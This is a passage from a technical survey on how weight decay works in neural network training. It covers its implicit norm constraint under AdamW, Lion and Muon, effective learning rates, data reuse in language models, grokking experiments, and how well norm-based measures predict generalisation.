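‖w_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖w‖ + η

If ‖w‖ is at most 1/λ before a step, it is also at most 1/λ afterwards, so weights inside the ball of radius 1/λ never leave it. If they start outside, the amount by which ‖w‖ exceeds 1/λ is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ at each step.

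In a simple optimiser related to Adam, u is the sign of each gradient, +1 or −1, and training can converge only where u = −λw. A weight with a nonzero gradient must then equal 1/λ or −1/λ, and only weights with zero gradient can lie in between. These are the first-order conditions for minimising the training error with every weight constrained to lie between −1/λ and 1/λ.

Take a single weight with the loss ½(w − 5)². With λ = 0.1, a squared-norm penalty moves the minimum from 5 to 4.55. Sign updates with decoupled weight decay limit w to at most 10, so they still lead to w = 5. With λ = 0.5, the penalty gives 3.33, while the sign updates stop at the limit, w = 2. (Both cases assume that the learning rate falls towards zero.)

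Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a corresponding result for AdamW. If it converges while training on the full dataset, with learning rates that never increase but add up to infinity, its final weights satisfy the first-order conditions for the problem

minimise R̂(w) over all w whose largest entry is at most 1/λ in absolute value

For a convex loss, these weights are a true minimum of the constrained problem. The theorem also requires Adam to average the squared gradients over at least as long a period as the gradients. Inside the ball, sign updates with weight decay are a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a constrained optimisation algorithm from 1956. Each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way towards a point on the boundary of the ball.

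Lion, an optimiser found by automated search, uses the sign of an average of past gradients. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion converges to a point satisfying the same conditions, again with a limit of 1/λ on the largest entry. Muon works on whole matrices. It averages past gradients and sets all the average's singular values to 1, so the update has spectral norm 1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that Muon with weight decay minimises the training error, in the same first-order sense, with each matrix's spectral norm at most 1/λ. The convergence guarantee assumes that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate.

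| Optimiser with decoupled weight decay | Effect on the training problem |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² |
| AdamW, if it converges | Limits the largest entry to 1/λ |
| Lion | Limits the largest entry to 1/λ |
| Muon | Limits the spectral norm to 1/λ |

AdamW and Muon fit the constraint reading better than ridge regression in one respect, because their radius, 1/λ, is known before training, whereas the ridge radius depended on the labels. But the balls are very large. With λ = 0.1, AdamW limits each entry to 10, which allows a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix a spectral norm of up to 10,000. Muon limits the spectral norm to 10, so the product of the spectral norms over ten layers can still reach 10¹⁰. And if a matrix is scale-invariant, meaning that rescaling it doesn't change the network's output, a ball of any positive radius in these norms still allows every function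 the matrix could otherwise produce.

### Do weights reach the limit?

At rest, a weight equals −1/λ times its average update, so it reaches the limit only if nearly all its updates have the same sign and the full size. This can happen when training on the full dataset, where the gradients have no sampling noise. Xie and Li trained a small two-layer transformer on the full Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, for 12,800 steps. They used λ = 1 and λ = 2, for which the limits are 1 and 0.5. With suitable averaging periods, the largest weight approached the limit under AdamW but kept growing under Adam with the penalty in the loss. The largest weight under AdamW also approached the limit when each batch held half the data. With Adam's default averaging periods, however, it did not stay within the limit.

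Language models are usually trained with a much smaller λ and much noisier gradients. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the equilibrium formula for AdamW gives a typical weight of about 0.04, far below the limit of 10. Xie and Li think weights are unlikely to reach the limit when gradient noise is large, because noise increases the denominator of Adam's update much more than its numerator.

Noise can also turn the constraint back into something like a penalty. In the single-weight example with λ = 0.1, suppose each gradient has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The gradients' signs mostly cancel, and their average is nearly proportional to the weight's distance from 5. This average balances the decay at w ≈ 2.2, so weight decay shrinks the weight considerably even though the constraint, a limit of 10, has no effect.

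*Cautious Weight Decay*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), tests whether the implied constraint is useful. Their method shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's update already moves it towards zero. This removes the constraint, so the training objective is the original loss. Among weights that minimise that loss, the method favours small ones. On language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters, it generally reached a lower validation loss than ordinary weight decay under AdamW, Lion and Muon, without retuning. The models therefore did not need the constraint to predict well. But the method still shrinks weights, so a preference for small weights may still be useful.

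### Which parts of a transformer are scale-invariant

In a convolutional network with batch normalisation after each convolution, every weight matrix except the last is usually scale-invariant. Transformers are more complicated. In most current language models, each block reads a normalised copy of a running sum of vectors and adds its result to that sum. The sum starts with the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words. The table shows what happens when we double one part and leave the rest unchanged.

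| Part | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | They count for more in the running sum than the blocks' results do |
| Query or key matrix | The attention scores double |
| Value or attention output matrix | The attention block adds twice as much to the sum |
| Feed-forward matrices | The feed-forward block adds a different amount to the sum |
| Output matrix | All the word scores double, so the predictions become more confident |

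None of these parts is scale-invariant by itself. Some newer models normalise the queries and keys, which makes their matrices scale-invariant. A model can also apply Weight Standardization, which normalises each unit's weights directly. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi note that transformers are not scale-invariant without such additions, but the weights of an ordinary GPT-2 often turned at close to the speed predicted for scale-invariant weights. The gradient of a weight that is not scale-invariant can have a component along the weight, and Kosson et al. showed that this component acts like a change in λ.

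However, a network can compute the same function with smaller weight matrices if the gains of its normalisation layers are larger, as in the networks with fixed weight norms that Wen and colleagues studied. In a standard transformer without biases, this works for the whole network at once. Halving every weight matrix, including the embeddings, halves the running sum, but normalisation cancels that change. Doubling every gain then makes up for the halved matrices that read from the sum.

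Practitioners commonly exempt the gains from weight decay. The whole transformer can then represent the same functions under any positive bound on the norm of its matrices, so the argument that weight decay limits the class of functions fails. If weight decay also covers the gains, shrinking the matrices and enlarging the gains to compensate increases the penalty on the gains, so the penalty can favour some functions over others.

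Training does not make this exact exchange, but gains can grow to compensate for shrinking weights. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports an example.

### Learning rates and stability

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of rules for choosing a large model's learning rate by tuning a small one. If a model is m times as wide, μP divides Adam's learning rate η for the hidden layers by m. With PyTorch's AdamW, one can then either multiply the weight decay coefficient λ by m, which keeps ηλ constant, or leave λ alone. Since the weights turn at a speed proportional to √(ηλ) at equilibrium, leaving λ alone makes a model 16 times as wide learn four times more slowly, a slowdown that μP is designed to produce.

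In practice, however, the best learning rate carried over well only when ηλ stayed constant. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues confirmed this earlier finding on LLaMA-style models with up to a billion parameters. To explain it, they measured how strongly a layer's updates line up with its inputs, relative to how strongly its weights do. Under μP, this ratio should grow as the square root of the width, so wider models need smaller relative updates. The ratio did grow with width this way at the start of training, but it soon fell to about 1 at every width. One reason is that each batch held about a million tokens, far more than the network's width, so the effects of different examples on an update interfered with each other.

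On this account, μP mainly makes the early relative updates smaller. Dividing η by 16 and multiplying λ by 16 makes the first ones 16 times smaller, and the difference disappears as the norms reach equilibrium. Raising the learning rate exponentially at the start could replace the μP rule in some runs, though it was less stable at high learning rates. In these models, λ works as a second learning-rate setting, chosen to keep the speed of learning constant rather than to reach a particular norm.

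Weight decay also affects training through the curvature of the loss, whether or not the network is scale-invariant. The sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. During training, the sharpness of a network's loss tends to rise until it hovers around this value, which researchers call the edge of stability. A squared-norm penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so one would expect the sharpness of the unpenalised loss to settle at 2/η − λ.

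Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found a much larger effect in fully connected networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the sharpness was expected to settle at 99.98 but settled at about 80. They attribute this gap to the direction of the weights. If longer weights make the loss sharper, every shrinking step lowers the sharpness, and above a critical λ this outweighs the loss's tendency to become sharper. In convolutional networks, the sharpness still settled near 2/η, but its oscillations died out faster. Weight decay delayed the edge of stability in both kinds of network but did not prevent it. At a sharpness of 80, the loss still rose on some steps, so training was not stable even though the sharpness was below the usual threshold.

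## Experiments that change or remove weight decay

If weight decay works by restricting the hypothesis class, a network trained with it should have trouble fitting noise, and one trained without it should overfit. If it works by changing the effective learning rate, a run without it should do just as well with a learning rate adjusted to compensate. Researchers have tested these predictions by changing the labels, the strength of weight decay, the learning rate and the norm itself.

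### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained standard networks on the result, without changing any other setting. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, fitted all 50,000 random labels. Its test accuracy was about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. It also fitted images of pure noise. The Rademacher complexity of the full class of functions these networks can compute is therefore close to its maximum, and a generalisation bound that covers the whole class is vacuous.

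Most of those runs used no weight decay. To measure its effect, Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on the true labels with and without it. Some runs also used random crops, which show the network a slightly different part of each image on every pass. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Random crops | With weight decay | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | yes | 89.05 | 89.31 |
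| Inception | no | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | no | 83.00 | 82.00 |
| AlexNet | yes | 81.22 | 79.66 |
| AlexNet | no | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | no | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | no | 50.39 | 50.51 |

Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every case. The test set has 10,000 images, so the difference in the first row is 26 images, which could easily be chance. AlexNet's difference of 156 images is probably real, but it is small compared with the accuracy the network reaches without weight decay.

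The effect was larger on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Without random crops or similar changes to the images, weight decay raised the test accuracy of a full-sized Inception network from 59.80% to 67.18%. It also lowered the training accuracy from 99.53% to 90.60%, so the gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 40 points to 23. A smaller hypothesis class would also worsen the fit to the training data and shrink the gap. Early stopping does not account for the difference, because the best test accuracy at any point in training was 72.57% with weight decay and 63.16% without.

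With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted every random label on CIFAR-10, but AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 87.81% of the random labels with weight decay and 95.20% without it.

Weight decay of ordinary strength does not generally stop a network from memorising noise, and networks can predict well without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the generalisation error. This does not show that the norm is irrelevant. They describe weight decay as a hard limit on the norm, with a radius set by its strength, but λ alone does not determine the radius. A network that fits random labels may end up with much larger weights than one that fits the true labels, so the random-label experiment does not show that both lie in the same norm ball. In the Inception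 network with batch normalisation, the size of most weights has no effect on the function anyway.

AlexNet had no batch normalisation, so weight decay could restrict it, and its failure to converge on random labels is what we would expect if weight decay limits what a network can learn. But a network can also fail to converge because training has become harder, even if some weights of moderate size would fit the labels. We can't tell which happened from one failure at one strength of weight decay.

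Training can still favour small weights without weight decay. In linear models, gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, using fixed features from a random convolutional network. The test error was 17% without a weight penalty and 15% with one. On MNIST, adding a penalty did not improve a similar model.

### Equal norms and different test errors

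D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), looked for networks that have the same norm but generalise differently. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, 0.1 or 0.25. After 250 passes through the data, they set the learning rate to 0.001 in all three runs and trained for another 250 passes.

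The three networks ended with the same weight norm and the same training loss, and therefore the same penalised loss. Their test errors differed, and only the runs that started with a large learning rate reached the best results. A bound that depends only on the norm and the training loss is the same for all three networks, so it can't explain why some did better. The experiment shows that a limit on the norm doesn't determine the test error by itself. The limit may still contribute to generalisation, since all three runs used weight decay.

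D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay helps by keeping training noisy. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can push the cross-entropy loss towards zero just by enlarging its weights. With two classes, the slope of the loss for one example is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. As p approaches 1, the gradients vanish, and so does the noise from their random differences between batches. Weight decay stops the weights from growing, so the loss levels off above zero and the noise persists as long as the learning rate stays high.

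The noise acts mainly along directions in which a change of weights changes the network's outputs. D’Angelo and colleagues conjecture that, on average, training then behaves as if it were looking for a stationary point of

R̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J‖²

where σ is the typical slope of the loss. The Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and ‖J‖² is the sum of their squares, averaged over the training examples. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, σ² is 0.0001. At a probability of 0.9 it is 0.01, and the last term counts a hundred times as much. On this account the useful penalty is the one on the Jacobian, and weight decay matters because it keeps σ from vanishing.

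They tested the conjecture with 90 combinations of η and λ on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The lowest test errors lay along a curve of roughly constant ηλ, and combinations with the same product had similar test errors and Jacobian norms. As ηλ increased, the training loss and the noise rose and the Jacobian norm fell, as the conjecture predicts. The test error was lowest at an intermediate value of ηλ.

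Other explanations also predict a dependence on ηλ. In scale-invariant layers, this product determines how fast the weights rotate at equilibrium. The Jacobian results are more specific, but they come from an average of the weights over recent steps. When D'Angelo and colleagues reduced the noise by lowering the learning rate instead of averaging, they found the opposite relation between the original learning rate and the Jacobian norm. They suggest that lowering η changes the noise and therefore the solution that training approaches. They do not prove the conjecture.

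Another experiment varied the amount of data by training a ResNet-18 for a fixed number of steps on between 10,000 and 5 million images, so the number of passes over the data ranged from 500 to one. With few images, the training error reached zero with or without weight decay, but weight decay lowered the test error. With a single pass, there was almost no generalisation gap, but weight decay still improved accuracy slightly because the network learned faster.

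### Language models trained in one pass

Large language models are often trained on so much text that they see each passage about once. Each batch is then a fresh sample, so the training loss is a nearly unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model this way and found that the gap between the two losses was close to zero even without weight decay. The final training loss was still lower with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 than with λ = 0.

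To find the reason, they recorded the ratio η/‖w‖ throughout the runs with weight decay. This ratio is the effective learning rate for Adam, whereas for plain gradient descent it is η/‖w‖². They then trained a model without weight decay, adjusting η at every step so that η/‖w‖ followed the recorded values. The whole loss curve matched the one from the run with weight decay. When they matched η/‖w‖² instead, training diverged early.

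The match also explains the shape of the curves. With weight decay, the effective learning rate stays higher, so the model moves away from its random starting point faster. The higher rate also adds noise, which keeps the loss higher for most of the run. When the learning rate falls towards the end, the noise shrinks and the loss drops below that of the model trained without weight decay.

The match required 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits of each number's fraction instead of 23, the matched run without weight decay diverged. In another test, with longer passages of text and an ordinary schedule with a peak learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without weight decay diverged late in training. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 prevented this, as did a lower learning rate, but the lower rate made training slower.

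In these runs, a change in the learning-rate schedule can replace weight decay, and there is no generalisation gap for a smaller hypothesis class to explain. D'Angelo and colleagues draw a stronger general conclusion. In their abstract they call weight decay "never useful as an explicit regularizer", though in their closing section they say "seldom". They put the improvement that Zhang and colleagues found on ImageNet at 1–2%, but without data augmentation it was 7.4 points and came with a worse fit to the training data. They also acknowledge that they ran no truly large-scale experiments.

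Weight decay doesn't help in all larger one-pass runs. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that billion-parameter models trained on 96 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) converged faster without it. The length of training seems to matter. Han and colleagues found that with 20 tokens per parameter, the λ with the lowest validation loss was 0.5 to 1.0, depending on the model. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 was better than 0.3 or 1.0.

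Both readings can explain this. Under AdamW, old contributions to the weights fade over about 1/(ηλ) steps. If the best fading time is a fixed fraction of the run, training seven times as long with the same η and batch size should lower the best λ by a factor of seven, for example from 0.6 to 0.09. The Gaussian prior implies the same change, because λ = 1/(ns²) and n has grown by a factor of seven. We therefore can't tell from the best λ alone whether weight decay is acting as a regulariser.

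### Language models that reuse their data

The supply of text is growing more slowly than the computing power for training, so developers increasingly train on the same text several times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case of training on only 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. Their models had 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest was 140 times the size usually recommended for that much text.

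They first kept λ at the usual 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model size. After a certain number of passes, the training loss kept falling while the validation loss rose, so the models were overfitting. Larger models did not solve the problem, and the one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

They then tuned λ as well. Starting from a reasonable guess, they changed one setting at a time (λ by a factor of 2), moved to any better combination, and stopped when no single change helped.

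| Parameters | Best λ | Passes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

For the two largest models, the best λ was 32 times the usual value of 0.1. With λ tuned, validation loss fell steadily with model size towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model at λ = 0.1. The usual recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the largest tuned model, and 2.29 times as much to match the estimated limit.

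Part of the factor of 32 comes from how short these runs were. At the usual λ = 0.1, the best 300-million-parameter model used a peak learning rate of 0.001 and trained for about 6,400 steps. Its learning rate fell to zero, averaging about half the peak, so ηλ added up to only 0.3 over the run. A weight that does not affect the loss would have kept 73% of its initial size. With the tuned settings the sum was about 31, enough to shrink such a weight almost to zero.

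Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, isolated the effect by comparing λ = 0.1 with λ = 1.0 and keeping every other setting the same. They trained models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes. In their simplest formula, the loss is what one would expect if all the text were new, plus

P·R·N/U

where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The coefficient P measures how badly repetition hurts. Raising λ to 1.0 lowered P by about 70%, so a model could make about three times as many extra passes for the same cost. In a single pass, however, λ = 1.0 gave a higher loss at every computing budget.

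Strong weight decay therefore helps only when there is enough compute to reuse the training data heavily. With 250 million distinct tokens, Lovelace and colleagues predicted that it would start to outperform the usual amount at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They tested this with roughly three times that much compute, using the model size and number of passes over the data that their formula recommended for each weight decay strength. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) was 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 with the usual amount.

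Weak regularisation had also distorted comparisons between types of model. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Diffusion language models instead fill in randomly masked tokens, and earlier studies found that they handle repeated data better. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that the usual λ of 0.1 failed to prevent overfitting in autoregressive models, and that raising it to 0.3 and 0.5 helped.

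In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared autoregressive and diffusion models using much stronger weight decay. They trained both types on 100 million distinct tokens, tuning the strong setting for the autoregressive model and using the same λ for the diffusion model. The table gives validation losses for models with 257 million parameters.

| Model | λ = 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
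|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's advantage disappeared. The second column does not show that it is worse, because its reported loss is only an upper bound on the true value. Xu and colleagues also found that masking some of the input improved autoregressive models that already had strong weight decay. The gain was about 0.03 for their largest model, so weight decay had left some overfitting that masking could remove.

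### Capacity control or optimisation

In these experiments weight decay reduces overfitting, and several results suggest that it does so by limiting what the model can learn. Strong weight decay raises the loss on fresh text but reduces the harm from repeating text, as restricting the model to a smaller class of functions would. Kim and colleagues found that the best λ rose with the number of parameters and fell with the amount of text, staying near 0.8 when the two grew in proportion. They also averaged the predictions of several models, which can cancel some of each model's errors. The best models for averaging were usually trained with half the weight decay and twice as many passes over the text as the best single model.

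But a high effective learning rate could produce much of this pattern. It keeps training noisy, which hurts in a single pass over the data but may also hinder memorisation, as in the mechanism that D'Angelo and colleagues propose for image classifiers. Lovelace and colleagues kept η fixed, so shrinking the weights also raised the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖. Kim and colleagues tuned η separately at λ = 0.1 and showed that changing the peak learning rate, up to their maximum of 0.003, could not replace weight decay. However, to match the effective learning rate that weight decay produces, η would have to rise as the weights grow, and they used the same falling schedule throughout.

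Another of their results is ambiguous for a similar reason. When Kim and colleagues mixed the original text with a large amount of text written by other models, the best λ for a model with 300 million parameters fell from 1.6 to 0.1. This is consistent with capacity control, since more data reduces the need to restrict the model. But training also took ten times as many steps, so the sum of ηλ over the run fell only from 31 to about 19.

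The most direct test would be to repeat the matching experiment on reused text, training without weight decay but with the effective learning rate of a run that has λ = 1.6. If the validation loss stayed high, the size of the weights would matter apart from its influence on the effective learning rate. None of these experiments matched the effective learning rate between weak and strong weight decay, so the question is open for reused text.

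### Grokking and the small-norm explanation

The usual example of grokking, the late rise in test accuracy, is addition modulo a prime p, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p. For p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs (a, b). The network trains on some of them and reaches full accuracy, while its accuracy on the others stays low for thousands of steps and then rises, often to nearly 100%. The network fits the training data both before and after this rise, so if weight decay causes the rise, it does so by favouring one function that fits the data over another.

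*Omnigrok* (Liu et al., 2022) explains grokking by the norm of the weights. It reports that training loss is high for small weights and low for all larger ones, whereas test loss is lowest in a "Goldilocks" zone of intermediate norm. A network that starts with large weights first fits the training data with a norm above this zone. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until they reach it, in a time proportional to 1/λ. Liu and colleagues could also induce grokking by enlarging the initial weights, which supports this explanation.

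The timing roughly matches a sweep over λ in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), which used p = 97, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten runs for each value of λ.

| λ | Runs that generalised | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

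As λ increases from 0.1 to 1, the network generalises earlier, though the number of steps it takes falls somewhat less than proportionally. If that number were inversely proportional to λ, the network would take around 130,000 steps to generalise at λ = 0.01, so those runs may have been too short. The two largest values of λ over-regularise the network.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) proposes that the network contains two circuits, groups of weights that each produce the right answers on the training data. One memorises the examples and the other computes the general rule. The network learns the general circuit more slowly, so memorisation comes first. But the general circuit needs a smaller norm to produce equally large scores, so weight decay then shifts the network towards relying on it.

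Varma and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time from a simplified model of this competition. When the general circuit was less efficient than the memorising one, the test loss never fell. When the network learned both circuits equally fast, the test loss fell without delay. In this account, the total norm falls because the general circuit takes over. Liu and colleagues propose the reverse, that the network generalises because the norm has fallen.

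### Grokking with no weight decay

Neither explanation covers every case. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The network still grokked, and its weight norm rose during training.

They attribute the delay to the network learning features late. At first it behaves like its neural tangent kernel and fits the data using its initial features, which it changes only later. One of their tasks is to learn the function ½(β·x)², which depends on a single direction β in D-dimensional space. The kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, whereas a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With a number of examples in between, the network can fit the training data with its initial features but predicts poorly on new data until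 its hidden units line up with β.

Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. If α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change at first and the delay is long. With a small α there was no delay. Large initial weights also keep the features nearly fixed, which would explain why Liu and colleagues could induce grokking by enlarging the initial weights. Reducing α alone also eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer from an earlier study of modular addition.

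*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Golechha found grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay and with a rising norm. Notsawo and colleagues induced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank solutions, and the Euclidean norm often grew as the network began to generalise. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle and colleagues, 2025) calls the causal role of the norm unclear and argues that the effective learning rate drives the change.

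### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues tested the causal claim by controlling the norm directly. They first trained two-layer networks on modular addition in the ordinary way, with AdamW and no normalisation layers. For p = 59 and λ = 1, test accuracy rose when the norm had fallen to about 55, whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. This apparent threshold varied with λ, from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to about 49 at λ = 3.

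They then trained new networks, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at ρ times the value at which grokking normally occurs. The networks generalised at every norm from ρ = 0.85 to 1.15, so no particular norm in this range was necessary for generalisation. The delay before they generalised grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled it. Rescaling the weights only once, midway through training, changed the delay by at most about 15%, because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

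This is strong evidence that the norm affects how soon these networks generalise. Weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor, and the rescaling cancels this shrinkage, so a falling norm is not necessary even here. The effective learning rate can't be the main reason for the norm's effect, because a norm 10% larger makes each relative step only about 10% smaller, and changing the learning rate had a much weaker effect than changing the norm. One possible explanation is that, without normalisation layers, a smaller norm limits the scores the network can produce, so training more strongly favours switching to a circuit that uses its weights efficiently. Truong and colleagues did not test this, because they did not intervene on the circuits.

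The dispute is now mainly about when the norm matters. The norm controls the delay in networks where it sets the scale of the output, but grokking can also occur with a rising norm or a different penalty. In an attention model without normalisation, Truong and colleagues found the same kind of law with twice the exponent. Layer normalisation altered the effect, as expected if the size of most weights no longer determines the size of the output. On sparse parity, where only a few input bits matter, holding the norm above its usual value did not reproduce the full delay.

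Measurements taken during ordinary training are harder to interpret, because a falling norm could be a cause of generalisation or a consequence of it, as in the two-circuit account. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with delayed generalisation and found that the norm fell in all of them, typically to 42% of its value when the network first fitted the training data. How fast the norm fell predicted when the network would generalise, but its value at that earlier point did not. A comparison of runs with matched norms in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), from the same group as the experiment with fixed norms, suggests that a change in the network's internal representations is a more immediate signal of generalisation than the norm.

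## Do norms predict which networks generalise?

Experiments that control the norm directly, like those on grokking, are rare and usually cover one task. A broader test is to train many networks in different ways and compare their norms with their generalisation gaps. If a norm bound explains why networks generalise, its main term should tend to be lower where the gap is smaller. Even a vacuous bound can pass this test, because only the order of the values matters.

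### Ranking pairs of networks

A measure ranks two networks correctly if the one with the lower value also has the smaller gap. Kendall's rank correlation counts how often this happens:

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / (all pairs)

Suppose three networks have norms of 10, 20 and 30 and gaps of 5%, 9% and 7%. The norm ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives about 0 and a reversed ranking gives −1. If there are no ties, the share of pairs ranked correctly is (1 + τ)/2.

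A measure can score well by tracking a single hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, such as depth or learning rate. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) considers a measure that ranks networks by depth and orders equally deep networks at random. This measure would reach τ = 0.362 across the paper's networks, although it cannot explain why two equally deep networks generalise differently. The paper therefore also computes τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, and averages it over all the groups and hyperparameters. The depth measure's average is only 0.11.

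### Two thousand networks with the same training loss

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Including five repetitions and a further set on SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01, and discarded the few that never got there. Without this rule, differences in training loss could have predicted the generalisation gap. Nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, but their gaps varied widely.

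| Measure | All networks | One hyperparameter at a time | Only λ varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.073 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.669 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.124 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | 0.551 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.338 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.741 |

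The parameter norm is the sum of squared weights that weight decay penalises. A network is sharper, as defined here, if a smaller change to its weights, relative to their size and in the worst direction, pushes the training error above 10%.

The spectral bound put only 23% of pairs in the right order, so the opposite of its prediction was usually correct. Much of this failure comes from depth, because deeper networks usually had smaller generalisation gaps, while the bound multiplies norms across layers and so tends to grow with depth. When only depth varied, the bound's correlation with the gap was −0.908, almost the same as the −0.909 for the number of weights, which norms were supposed to improve on. The bound's correlation was also negative for each of the other six hyperparameters.

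The correlation also reversed for dropout, which switches off random units during training. More dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but went with larger norms. When only the dropout rate varied, the correlation was −0.516 for the parameter norm and −0.762 for the spectral bound. The path norm had a correlation of 0.270 and was the only norm in the table with a positive correlation for all seven hyperparameters.

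The last column is the most relevant to weight decay. Among networks that differed only in λ, the parameter norm ranked about 56% of pairs correctly, little better than chance. Predicting that the network with the higher λ has the smaller gap ranked 87% of pairs correctly (τ = 0.735). If a higher λ had always led to a smaller norm, the norm would have had the same score, so at equal training loss a higher λ must often have gone with a larger norm. Perhaps networks with stronger weight decay took longer to reach the required loss and their weights grew in the meantime, but Jiang and colleagues did not investigate this. Weight decay usually narrowed the gap in these networks, but the size of the final weights does not explain why.

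The distance from the initial weights did worse still, with a correlation of −0.669. Jiang and colleagues found that the correlation was also negative among networks trained without weight decay, so the negative sign is probably not due only to weight decay pulling the weights towards zero and away from where they started.

They also tried to get closer to causes by testing how much a measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger generalisation gap, once one or two hyperparameters are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spectral bound scored 0.036, the path norm 0.024 and the parameter norm 0.004. The true gap with random noise of 5 percentage points added scored only 0.050, so 0.036 is not as low as it looks. But the test ignores the direction of the relationship, and the spectral bound is related to generalisation in the opposite direction to what the theory suggests.

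### Sharpness with and without a norm

PAC-Bayes bounds with Gaussian noise depend on the weight norm relative to the amount of noise the weights can tolerate. A measure of this kind using random noise had a correlation of 0.293 with generalisation across all networks, and one using the worst direction had a correlation of 0.400. Dropping the norm made no significant difference, so most of the predictive power came from the tolerance.

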